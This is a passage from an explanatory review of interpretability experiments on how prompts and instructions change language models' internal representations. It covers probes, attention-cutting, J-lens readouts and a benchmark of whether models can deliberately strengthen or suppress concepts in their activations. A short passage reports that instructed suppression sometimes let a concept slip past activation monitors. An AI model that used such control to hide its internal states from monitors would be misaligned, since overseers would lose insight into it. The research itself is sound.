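| EWOK | Is the situation plausible? | Ali, 35 years older than Wei, is Wei's parent / is Wei's child |
| ToM (theory of mind) | Does the last sentence fit the story? | A banana moved to the green basket is there / is in the red cupboard |

The main results come from Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. One of the three prompt layouts puts the sample first and serves as a control, because an instruction that comes later cannot affect how the model processes the sample tokens. If the instruction helped a model pick out the relevant property as it read, probes at the sample tokens should perform better when the instruction comes first.

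The layout made almost no difference to probe accuracy at the sample tokens, which varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points across layouts, compared with ±2.2 at the output tokens. Accuracy peaked around layer 15 at the sample tokens and around layer 17 at the output tokens. This is consistent with the model forming a judgement as it processes the text and then carrying it over to the answer.

Both spreads are small, but individual answers varied more than the averages indicate. The models answered correctly about 66% of the time with the instruction first and about 63% with the sample first, but their answers were the same in these two layouts on only 77% of items. Their answers were the same in all three layouts on 48%. Predictions for individual items changed much less across layouts with the sample-token probes than with the output-token probes, so most of the variation in the answers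 seems to arise after the models have read the sample.

To relate the probes to the answers, Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which checks how often two measures put a pair of cases in the same order. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs that both measures rank the same way and $D$ the pairs that they rank in opposite ways. Across models, tasks and layouts, τ between output-token probe accuracy and answer accuracy was 0.62, so the two agreed on the order of about 81% of pairs. For sample-token probes it was −0.15, or roughly 43% of pairs, slightly worse than a coin toss.

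The contrast probably understates how much the encoding of the sample matters. The negative figure pools different tasks, and a task that is easy for a probe can be hard for the model to answer. When items were compared within each task, τ at the sample tokens was always positive, ranging from 0.15 for theory of mind to 0.37 for BLiMP.

The figure for the output tokens may also be inflated. Probes on these tokens matched the model's answers best in the earliest layers, where a vector still mostly encodes the identity of its own token. If that token is the answer "yes" or "no", a probe can read the answer directly from it, which guarantees a correlation with behaviour. Waldis and colleagues also report that sample-token probes matched the answers on up to 35% of items and output-token probes on up to 60%. These percentages are hard to interpret because unrelated yes-or-no verdicts would match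 about half the time.

Waldis and colleagues tested this more directly with an unrelated instruction. They asked the models whether each text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times, then probed for the original judgement, such as grammaticality, which was now irrelevant to the task. Probe accuracy fell by 10.0 points at the output tokens but by only 2.0 at the sample tokens. The models therefore registered grammar, plausibility and the other properties almost as well when the instruction had nothing to do with them.

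The models had more trouble when the prompt changed what the answer words meant. Waldis and colleagues told them to say "no" for acceptable texts and "yes" for unacceptable ones, or to answer "apple" and "banana". Accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, while the sample-token probes changed little. The effect on the output-token probes is less clear, because the appendix text describes it as minor and a figure caption as substantial. If the appendix text is right, the models still had the judgement when they answered, but often failed to convert it into the word the prompt required.

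### Cutting attention to the instruction

Waldis and colleagues test for a causal effect by cutting attention paths in prompts that put the instruction first. The full cut stops every later token from attending to the instruction. The prompt-only cut stops only the sample tokens, so the output tokens can still attend to it directly.

The full cut lowered answer accuracy by 58.0 points but sample-token probe accuracy by only 0.8. The prompt-only cut lowered answer accuracy by 4.0 points and sample-token probe accuracy by 0.8. Waldis and colleagues conclude that an instruction acts mainly as a filter during production, selecting from what the model has already encoded.

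The two drops of 0.8 are one result. Both cuts stop the instruction from reaching the sample tokens, which the later output tokens can't affect, so the sample tokens have the same vectors in both cases.

The 58-point fall is also less informative than it looks. Accuracy falls from about 66% to about 8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Losing the relevant information cannot by itself push a model below chance, so the model must either be systematically wrong or give replies other than "yes" or "no", which count as errors. Invalid replies are much more likely to be the cause, because the cut removes the whole instruction, including the request to answer only with those two words.

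If the models had kept the format and lost everything else, the cut would have lowered their scores by about 16 points. If at least half of their valid answers were right, no more than about 16% of their replies could have been valid. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the 58 points as an upper bound on what the loss of task information explains. Their output-token probes support that reading. The probes lost only 3.0 points, so most of the judgement was still readable from the output tokens even though those tokens had no access to the question.

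*Instruction Anchor* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which separates the words that state the task from the words that state the format. Its instructions tell a model which modality of its input, such as text or images, to follow. Blocking attention between the cues in the input and the words that name the modality greatly reduced compliance, but blocking it between the cues and the format words made little difference. The result was the same when the two parts of the instruction swapped places. For these instructions, the wording of the task therefore matters independently of the format.

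On individual tasks, the prompt-only cut lowered accuracy on BLiMP by 13.0 points, raised accuracy on theory of mind by 6.0, and hardly changed accuracy on oLMpics and EWOK. The output tokens keep full access to the instruction, so any effect on the answers must begin at the sample tokens. Yet the grammaticality probe at those tokens lost no more than about 2 points. The instruction therefore seems to change the encoding of a sentence in a way that affects the answer but that the probe largely fails to detect.

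Part of the 13 points could come from the cut itself, which puts the model in a state it is not normally in. Cutting attention to an irrelevant text of the same length would show how much. If the effect remains with that control, it satisfies half of the test for an override. The remaining step would be to find what changed in the vectors.

Waldis and colleagues explain the theory-of-mind result by suggesting that the instruction interferes with the model's encoding of the story. Theory of mind was also the only task on which the models did better with four examples than with an instruction, which fits this explanation, though the examples might have helped for other reasons. Such interference would still mean that the instruction changes how the model reads the story, in this case for the worse.

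Waldis and colleagues propose that a system could save memory by giving less priority to its stored representations of the instruction while it processes the sample. The results of the prompt-only cut suggest that this would harm judgements of plausibility only slightly, but judgements of grammar considerably.

### Larger models and instruction-tuning

Waldis and colleagues also found more task information in larger models. From the Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 32 billion, task information rose by 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the sample tokens. For OLMo-2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the increases were 30% and 20%. Accuracy at the sample tokens grew gradually with model size. At the output tokens, accuracy stayed nearly flat across layers in Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, while larger Qwen models reached much higher accuracy and held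 it over more layers.

Instruction-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, had a similarly uneven effect. Tuned models produced nearly the same curves as their base models at the sample tokens, but they had substantially more task information at the output tokens, especially for knowledge and reasoning. Waldis and colleagues connect this to Zhou and colleagues' Superficial Alignment Hypothesis (2023), according to which the later stages of training mostly affect how a model expresses what it already encodes.

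Both comparisons use only the instruction-first layout. They show where a bigger or better-trained model has more information, but not how much the instruction changes how the model reads the sample. A large model could show the largest gain in information at the output and still encode the sample differently for different instructions.

Other evidence suggests that later training does change what a model computes as it reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model's J-space before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. Probes for grammaticality or plausibility would probably not detect these reactions.

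### What a probe for one label can miss

Each probe in the experiments by Waldis and colleagues measures a single property. In the letter-counting test, for example, they probed for grammaticality and the other original judgements. Accuracy for grammaticality could have stayed stable even if the models had also begun to track the letter "a" at the sample tokens. The result therefore shows that the old process continued, but not whether the instruction started a new one.

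If researchers train a new probe for each layout, they also can't tell whether the direction that encodes the property changes between layouts, because each probe is fitted to its own layout. To detect such a change, they would have to train a probe on one layout and test it on the other.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show how much this can matter. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied both possible answers in turn. On the activations at the answer word they trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones. Then they applied the same classifier to new questions after telling the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer accordingly. Their measure was

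$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i}\left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score for an answer, $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the false one. A positive margin means that true answers score higher.

The margin was clearly positive before the instruction and considerably smaller after it. After two worked examples of reversed answers it was negative, so the classifier now rated false answers as the factual ones. The model still represented the difference between true and false answers, however. When Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the classifier's training data, they found a direction that separated the two with or without the instruction. They suspect that the original direction tracked something closer to the answer the model treats as appropriate, which is normally the true one.

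The instruction changed one direction that usually correlates with truth and left another in place. Either probe alone would therefore have been somewhat misleading, since a fixed probe would have suggested that the instruction overrode the model's representation of truth, and a retrained probe that nothing changed. Because the measurements come from the answer word, which follows the question, the experiment concerns what Waldis and colleagues call production. It does not show that the model encoded the question differently.

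### Asking for the name of a property

The tense experiment in the previous section is one of six in which Gurnee and colleagues ask Claude either to predict the next word of a passage or to name a property of the text. The other five properties are the next word's part of speech, British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. Gurnee and colleagues count the positions in the passage where the property's name is among the top ten J-lens words.

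The part-of-speech passage leads up to an adjective. When the question asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readout at any position in the passage. When the question asked which part of speech would come next, Claude answered "adjective", and words related to that label appeared in the readout at three positions. In the other pairs, too, the label appeared at few or no positions under the next-word question and at several under the naming question. As with tense, Claude's predictions fit the property every time. For example, it predicted "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

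Six examples show that a question can have this effect, but not how often it does. The naming question also mentions parts of speech, though not the word "adjective", so it could make grammatical terms in general more available. Checking whether "noun" and "verb" also rose would show how specific the effect is.

A larger experiment suggests that such labels can change while the model's underlying representation of the text stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, or that a lowercase word was in capitals. They used 24 texts for each case and took two measurements at the text's tokens. One was the strength of the label, such as "python", in the J-lens. The other came from a probe for the property itself, built from the average difference between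 real examples with and without it. They removed the part of this probe that lies in the J-space so that the two measurements could differ.

Instructing the model to imagine the property typically raised the label by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Genuine examples, such as Python code and past-tense sentences, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The label and the representation of the property can therefore vary separately, at least when the instruction asks the model to imagine something false about the text.

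This makes the two groups' results compatible. Waldis and colleagues probe for judgements that the models make anyway, using the whole activation averaged over all the sample tokens. Since the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in an activation, a label that appeared at 3 positions in a 30-token passage could make up at most about 1% of the variance across the passage. The label would add little to a probe that already detects the judgement from the rest of the activation.

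On this account, the naming question overrides the process that makes the label available but not the one that detects the property. Both processes operate on the sample tokens, so stable probe results don't show that instructions affect only the output.

The difference between the models is another possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Waldis and colleagues mainly used. Smaller models may add fewer labels while they read. The J-lens also works on small open models, so researchers could apply it to the sample tokens from the five judgement tasks, with and without the instruction.

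### Marking list items while reading

A question can have a larger effect on how the model reads the text when it defines a property the model would otherwise have no reason to compute. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies such questions in Llama-70B. A typical prompt lists several objects and asks the model to find the fruit.

When the question follows the list, the causal mask forces the model to encode the items without it. Each item's vector gains the item's usual attributes. At the end of the prompt, a small set of attention heads in the middle layers then picks out the item that fits. Sen Sharma and colleagues call them filter heads. The weights that such a head gives to earlier positions are

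$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $K$ contains one key vector for each position up to the current one, $d$ is the length of these vectors, and $q$ is the query vector at the last token. The query specifies what the head looks for, and the keys of the list items carry their meanings.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by recording the query vectors on a prompt for finding the fruit in a list and inserting them into a prompt for finding the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model chose it in 86% of 512 cases. The method also worked across languages and list formats. It succeeded only 4% of the time when the task was to find a rhyming word, so these heads seem to select by meaning rather than sound.

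The same transplant had little effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model then relies more on a different method, in which it evaluates each item as it reads it and stores a flag in the item's vector that indicates whether the item matches. This method resembles eager evaluation in programming, which computes a result as soon as possible, while the other resembles lazy evaluation, which waits until the result is needed. The word "plum" could thus receive a match flag after a request for a fruit but not after a request for a vehicle, even if the list is the same.

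The question changes how the model encodes its input, and the model uses the stored result to answer. Other processes are unchanged, since the model has to recognise a plum as a fruit before it can decide whether it matches. The model may attach the same attributes to "plum" in both cases, with only the match flag depending on the question.

The judgement tasks leave less room for such flags. Whether an item matches depends on the request, but whether a sentence is grammatical does not, and the models encode much of that without an instruction. Eager evaluation might still make the judgement somewhat easier to read at the sample tokens. The loss of up to 2 points in the upper layers for BLiMP and StereoSet after the prompt-only cut could be a sign of this.

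Waldis and colleagues average over the sample's tokens, which could hide a stronger effect. A model can evaluate a list item as soon as it has read the word, but a sentence may not reveal its mistake until near the end. A stored evaluation would then be present at only the last few tokens. Llama-70B is also roughly nine times the size of their main models, so the difference may partly reflect scale. Probing the last sample token separately, in models of several sizes and under several questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

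## Thinking about, or not thinking about, a concept on request

When an instruction changes both what a model encodes and what it answers, the two effects are hard to separate. A copying task avoids this by fixing the answer. The model has to write out a given sentence word for word, and is also told either to think or not to think about something unrelated. If it copies the sentence correctly under both instructions, any difference in the activations at the copied tokens is not visible in its reply.

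*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced this task. Two versions of the prompt tell the model to write a sentence and nothing else. One adds "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence", and the other replaces "Think" with "Don't think". Although the prompt uses the word "think", the experiment measures only how strongly the model's activations represent aquariums.

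To measure this, Lindsey first obtained a concept vector for each word. The model received the request "Tell me about aquariums", and the activation just before its reply, minus the average activation for the same request about other words, gave the vector:

$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{w \in B} h_w$$

Here $h_c$ is the activation for the concept $c$, and $B$ is the set of other words. The strength of the concept at each copied token is the cosine similarity between the token's activation and $v_c$. The same calculation with the vectors of unrelated words gives a baseline.

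The instruction to think about aquariums produced a clear representation of them in Claude Opus 4.1, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The representation spiked on certain tokens, with no obvious pattern. It was weaker under "Don't think" but still slightly above zero. Results varied considerably with the sentence and the word, but on average all the Claude models Lindsey tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly under "Think" than under "Don't think". Most stayed above the baseline even under "Don't think".

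The gap between the two instructions usually opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed near the end. In Opus 4.1, the concept faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no influence on the next word. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above the baseline there. Lindsey compares this to a motor impulse to say the word. Newer models may actively suppress the word, or they may just be more confident about the next word of the sentence, so that this prediction outweighs everything else. In open-weight models, confidence in the next word typically forms before the concept fades, but the two timings are not clearly related across concepts.

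### Rewards and bare mentions

Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", or "punished". Although neither version directly tells the model whether to think about aquariums, the representation was stronger when the model was promised a reward than when it was threatened with punishment. In Opus 4.1, the results were very similar to those for direct instructions.

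Positive and negative wording alone might have caused the difference. Lindsey therefore tested pairs such as "There is such a thing as aquariums" versus "There is no such thing as aquariums", and "I often think about aquariums" versus "I don't often think about aquariums". These pairs produced much smaller gaps or none. The most informative control was "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", which keeps the reward and nearly all the words but has the user do the thinking. It also had a weak effect at most, so the difference seems to depend on whether the prompt gives the model itself a reason to represent the concept.

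The effect appears in Claude and in 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, which range from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In the open-weight models, incentives produce a somewhat smaller gap than instructions, and the control sentences produce a much smaller one.

### Holding a concept, a sum or a count

A concept vector detects only the concept it was made for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used a similar copying task with the J-lens, which can show other concepts too. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first at a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" close behind. Words such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused" also ranked high, so the model represented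 the task of concentrating as well as the citrus fruits.

The next instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the readout moved from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine", and then to "seven" in later ones. The prompt supplied neither result, so the instruction had started a calculation that copying did not need. In another test, Claude had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a 40-character line, "forty" appeared alongside near misses such as 39 and 41.

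The target appeared in the readout on a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger Claude models. Counting was much less reliable than the other tasks and depended heavily on the wording. In Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of top-ranked numbers matched the true line length, depending on the phrasing.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude two of these side tasks at once. When it had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, the two concepts shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. When it had to concentrate on a concept and work out a sum, the other was present at only 9% of the tokens where one was, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. Both usually appeared somewhere in the sentence, but the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Holding a concept therefore takes little capacity, but a silent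 calculation seems to require tokens that it doesn't share with another task.

### The white bear effect

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no instruction. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, and Gurnee and colleagues found a parallel in Claude. The target concept was almost absent from the J-lens readout when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared on some trials when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task, and on far more when the prompt asked Claude to think about it.

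But an instruction to ignore a concept has to name it, and in the mention-only control, naming a concept or a sum brought it up almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. "Whatever you do, do not think about X" brought up the target about as often as mentioning it did. In every model, the target came up much less often when the instruction called it irrelevant than when it was only mentioned.

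Most of the white bear effect in this experiment comes from mentioning the concept at all. The prohibition doesn't seem to bring up the concept more than any other mention would, but it also fails to remove it. The result for "irrelevant" shows that an instruction with the right wording can reduce a concept's presence in the J-space.

A model may also need to represent a concept in order to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. They then removed the J-lens vector for "France" from the early layers of the range where the J-space is active. Claude could still name France when asked to, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when asked to avoid it. Removing the vector for a different country did much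 less harm. The experiment measured what the model says, not what it represents while copying, but it suggests that "don't" might leave a concept in place because a process that checks an answer against "France" has to keep track of France.

### "Damn" and "fail"

Gurnee and colleagues next compared a post-trained Claude model with its base model to see what else appears when suppression fails. Both models had to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about one of 40 concepts, mostly famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied perfectly, and in nearly every trial the concept was among the top five words of the readout at some token, whichever instruction the model received.

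The post-trained and base models differed in the other words that reached the top five. When the models were told not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials with the post-trained model, against 17% with the base model, and "damn" did in 82%, against 30%. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that "damn" is a trace of metacognition, in which the model monitors its own thinking and notices its failure, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction might cause them directly, since people often fail when told not to think of something, and post-training could teach a model to associate the two. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations because the concept came up in almost every trial, leaving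 hardly any successes for comparison. A wording that sometimes works, such as calling the concept irrelevant, would make the comparison possible. If "fail" appeared mainly on the trials where the concept did too, the case for monitoring would be stronger.

### A benchmark for 25 open models

The experiments so far show that instructions change what a model represents. They don't show how precise this control is or how much it differs between models. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested both in 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while receiving instructions about 10 concepts, such as bread and lightning. The study computed its concept vectors the same way Lindsey did.

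For their readout, Kowalski and colleagues used the projection of each token's activation $r_t$ onto the concept direction $\hat{v}_c$, scaled to length 1:

$$p_t = r_t \cdot \hat{v}_c = \lVert r_t \rVert \cos(r_t, \hat{v}_c)$$

Unlike the cosine alone, the projection also depends on the length of the activation. They averaged it over the copied tokens and expressed the effect of an instruction as

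$$d'_c = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{instruction}} - \bar{r}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{SD}(r_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{instruction}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{baseline}}$ are the mean projections over the 50 sentences with the instruction and with no instruction at all. The denominator is the standard deviation across sentences in the baseline. If the baseline projection averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the instruction raises it to 220, then $d'$ is 6.

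Five of the benchmark's six measures use $d'$ or a similar standardised difference. The sixth, Dial Rank, is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the concept's strength always follows the requested order.

| Measure | What it tests | Range over the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Does "think about" raise the concept above the baseline? | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Does "do not think about" push it below the baseline? | −0.35 to 1.45 |
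| Dial Rank | Do four requested intensities come out in the right order? | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Is the concept stronger in the requested part of the sentence? | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | How far does the concept rise on the type of word where it is weakest? | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Layer Targeting | Is the concept concentrated at a requested layer? | −0.035 to 0.054 |

To combine the measures, Kowalski and colleagues put each result $s_i$ on a common scale and took a geometric mean:

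$$p_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_i}{2D_i}, \qquad S = 2\left(\prod_{i=1}^{6} p_i\right)^{1/6} - 1$$

The constant $D_i$ sets what counts as full control on a measure, so no control gives $p_i = 0.5$ and full control gives 1. The overall score $S$ ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because $S$ is a geometric mean, which penalises any weak measure, a model that got full marks on four measures, could not target layers, and suppressed a concept exactly to the baseline would score only about 0.59. Llama's score is therefore close to the maximum for a model without abilities that almost none of the 25 models have. The measures also overlap, and according to the benchmark's own analysis, they amount to about four independent ones.

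### Strength, timing and layers

In most models, the projection rose with the requested intensity when the prompt asked for 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. It rose in the right order almost every time in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and less consistently in the GPT-OSS models. This measures only order, so a small but regular increase scores as well as a large one. Adverbs were less reliable than numbers. "Think intensely" strengthened the concept in some models but weakened it in Mistral Small 3.1.

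Models could also roughly control where in a sentence they thought about a concept. Kowalski and colleagues asked them to think about it only at the beginning, once in the middle, or only at the end, and compared the results with an ordinary instruction to think about it throughout. The instruction for the end worked best, with the projection rising sharply over the last third of the sentence, and the other two had weaker effects. More exact instructions, such as to begin after the fourth word, strengthened the concept in the right area but did not make it start or stop at the right moment.

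The concept was strongest at punctuation marks and at words like "the" and "a", which may help to explain Lindsey's spikes. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that activations at these tokens have room for the concept because copying the tokens requires little specific information. But models could not concentrate the concept on a requested kind of token when told to think about it only on punctuation or only on adjectives.

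For Layer Targeting, the prompt named a layer and gave the model's total number of layers, but no model concentrated the concept at that layer. One reason to expect this is that additions to the residual stream persist, so confining a concept to layer 20 would require layer 21 to erase it. Another is that control occurs mainly in the second half of the network, and a layer cannot influence earlier ones.

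Making the task harder did not clearly weaken this control. Kowalski and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials of increasing difficulty while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, but thinking about the concept made no detectable difference to accuracy at any level. The concept's strength relative to other concepts declined slightly, though this could be due to chance. The accuracy result agrees with the finding that holding a concept in mind has little effect on Claude's task performance, but this experiment tested only one model.

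### Size and training

Larger models do not control their activations better on this benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B outscored Llama 3.3 70B (0.346), and the largest model, GLM 5.2 (744 billion parameters), scored 0.271. In the 14-model comparison, the gap between "think" and "don't think" also showed no clear trend with size. Within most families, newer models scored lower, which fits Lindsey's observation that the gap is typically larger in earlier and less capable Claude models.

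The J-lens results suggest the opposite, as held concepts appeared more often in larger Claude models. Both findings can be true because they rely on different measures. A concept can rank first among the words the model is ready to output and still make up little of the activation, just as the whole J-space makes up little of it. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may have shifted to subtler forms that their projection misses.

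The score rises during training, mostly before post-training. Kowalski and colleagues tracked it using the Olmo models' public checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, it rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 in the finished base models, and then only slightly, to 0.42 and 0.40 respectively, after post-training. No stage trained the models to control their activations. Much of the early increase may come from learning to follow instructions, which all these measures require.

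The Olmo figures have no error bars, and they include only trials in which the model copied the sentence well enough. The share of trials included varied a lot between checkpoints, from 41% to more than 99% in the smaller model, so the scores are not all based on comparable sets of trials. Still, post-training added little to Olmo's control, whereas in Claude it greatly increased the words that accompany failed suppression. If both patterns hold across models, a model's reaction to the instruction develops largely separately from its ability to carry it out.

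### Does suppression reach the baseline?

The studies' results seem to differ on whether "don't think" returns a concept to the level it would have without any instruction. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the request and the way the result is measured.

| Source | Wording | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | "Don't think about X" | Cosine, averaged over tokens | Slightly above baseline in most models |
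| Gurnee and colleagues | "Do not think about X" | J-lens rank, best token and layer | Far above baseline, about level with a mention |
| Gurnee and colleagues | "X is irrelevant" | J-lens rank, best token and layer | Above baseline, well below a mention |
| Kowalski and colleagues | "Do not think about X" | Projection, averaged over tokens | At or just below baseline in most models |

In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine and the projection diverged. Under "do not think", the cosine in the later layers stayed above the baseline, but the activations became shorter, so the projection, which is the cosine times the activation's length, was near the baseline. To use invented numbers, an activation with length 100 and a cosine of 0.10 with the concept has a projection of 10. If the instruction shortens the activation to 80 and raises the cosine to 0.125, the projection is still 10, although the concept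 makes up a larger share of the activation.

Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each sublayer processes it, so later layers respond mainly to its direction. The cosine is therefore the better measure in these models, and by that measure Gemma had not fully suppressed the concept.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a failure to suppress a concept. If the concept is strong at one token of a twelve-token sentence and absent elsewhere, the average barely changes, but suppression fails under a test that counts the concept as present when it ranks first anywhere. The Suppress measure also uses the layer where suppression works best. Even so, 6 of the 25 models did not get below the baseline, and only Gemma 4 31B got more than one standard deviation below it.

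The models probably differ too. Kowalski and colleagues report that in simple tasks, this degree of control was enough to make several kinds of activation monitor miss a suppressed concept, though not reliably. In most open models, an instruction can bring the average strength of a concept back to about its normal level, but it often leaves a trace in the direction of the activation or at individual tokens. There is little evidence that an instruction can push a concept much below the level it would have had if the model had never thought of it.

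### Deliberate control or a tagged word

Lindsey offers a simpler explanation for these results than a model deliberately controlling its own thoughts. Some attention heads probably give a little weight to all earlier tokens, and so carry a trace of "aquariums" to every token that follows, which would explain why merely mentioning the word has an effect. An instruction to think about the word could then tag something in the context as worth attending to, and heads that respond to the tag would carry more of the concept forward. An instruction not to think about it would either add no tag or add one that reduces attention.

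A small change in an attention score is enough for a noticeable effect. If a head gives the concept a share $w$ of its attention and the tag adds $\delta$ to the concept's score, then

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{\delta}\,\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $\delta = 2$, a share of 1% becomes about 7%. This can happen without the model inspecting its own activations. Models constantly have to choose what to write about based on earlier text, and Lindsey suspects that an instruction to "think about" something uses the machinery for "talk about".

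The reward prompts rule out the simplest form of this idea, in which the tag is on the concept word itself. In "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", the word "aquariums" comes before "rewarded", so under the causal mask its vectors are the same if the sentence ends in "punished". The difference must come from later tokens, which could combine the concept with the promised reward and then be attended to, or from the copied tokens, which could attend to the concept more or less strongly. Lindsey's account is consistent with this because it also allows the model to mark the upcoming sentence.

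Several findings fit such a mechanism. The effect appears in a model with only 270 million parameters and shows no clear trend with size, which would be surprising if it depended on a sophisticated ability to monitor internal states. The control is also coarse, as one would expect if attention spreads a concept over a whole sentence. The mechanism can fairly easily produce graded intensity, since a tag can be stronger or weaker. Placing a concept at the end of a sentence requires more, because the model must also track how much of the sentence it has copied.

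Silent arithmetic requires more than carrying a word forward from the prompt. A prompt that contains only 3² − 2 has no "seven" for an attention head to fetch, so the model has to calculate it. "Nine" and "seven" appeared in order across the layers at a single copied token, which suggests that the model did at least part of the calculation there, instead of finishing it while reading the instruction and using attention to carry the result forward. This isn't evidence of self-monitoring, since a model can start a calculation because the prompt asks for one, just as it does when it has to write down the answer.

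Evidence for deliberate control would have to show that the model detects its activations and adjusts them in response. An earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this. As Lindsey describes it, they gave models examples labelled according to the models' activations along a chosen direction, and the models learned to report and shift those activations. But the examples also had meanings in common, so a model could recognize these and prepare to write something similar. That would shift its activations as a by-product, even when the experimenters replaced its words with their own.

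Lindsey accepts that the copying task has a similar weakness, although telling the model to write nothing else reduces it. When Baldelli and colleagues gave models feedback on their activations but held the text fixed, most showed no control and the rest showed very little. Their task was harder, since the models had to work out from a score what to change, whereas "think about aquariums" names the target. That difference is a reason to prefer the simpler account, because the effect is large when the prompt supplies the concept and nearly disappears when the model has to find it by monitoring itself.

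Lindsey did not trace the attention heads involved, so tagging remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by letting the model copy half the sentence and then blocking all attention from the remaining tokens to the instruction. If the concept vanished at once, the model had been fetching it from the instruction for each token. If it persisted, the model must have been getting it from the tokens already copied.

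## Automatic processing outside the reportable representations

In the J-lens experiments so far, researchers mostly changed the prompt and looked for the effect in the J-space, the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can express. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also keep the prompt fixed, edit the J-space, and record which behaviours change. If a behaviour stays the same, they call the computation behind it automatic, meaning that it does not causally depend on the J-space. Many of their examples fit the word's usual association with well-practised skills, but they accept that the match with what people do automatically is only partial.

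### Swapping the language of a passage

The first test uses eight short prose passages whose language is obvious but never named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to name the language, answer a question that requires knowing it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. During each task, a coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two languages, such as "Spanish" and "French", in the activations at the question's tokens.

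| Task for a Spanish passage | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (after a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |

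Across the eight passages, the reported language and the answers that depend on it followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap hardly affected the continuations or the detection of a foreign sentence. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks, so the model had "Spanish" in its J-space while continuing the passage but apparently did not use it.

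The result for the foreign sentence is weaker than it looks because the swap turns "Spanish" into "French" and "French" into "Spanish". If the model detected the foreign sentence by comparing the two labels, it would still find them different after the swap and answer "yes". Removing both labels, or making them equally strong, would be a better test.

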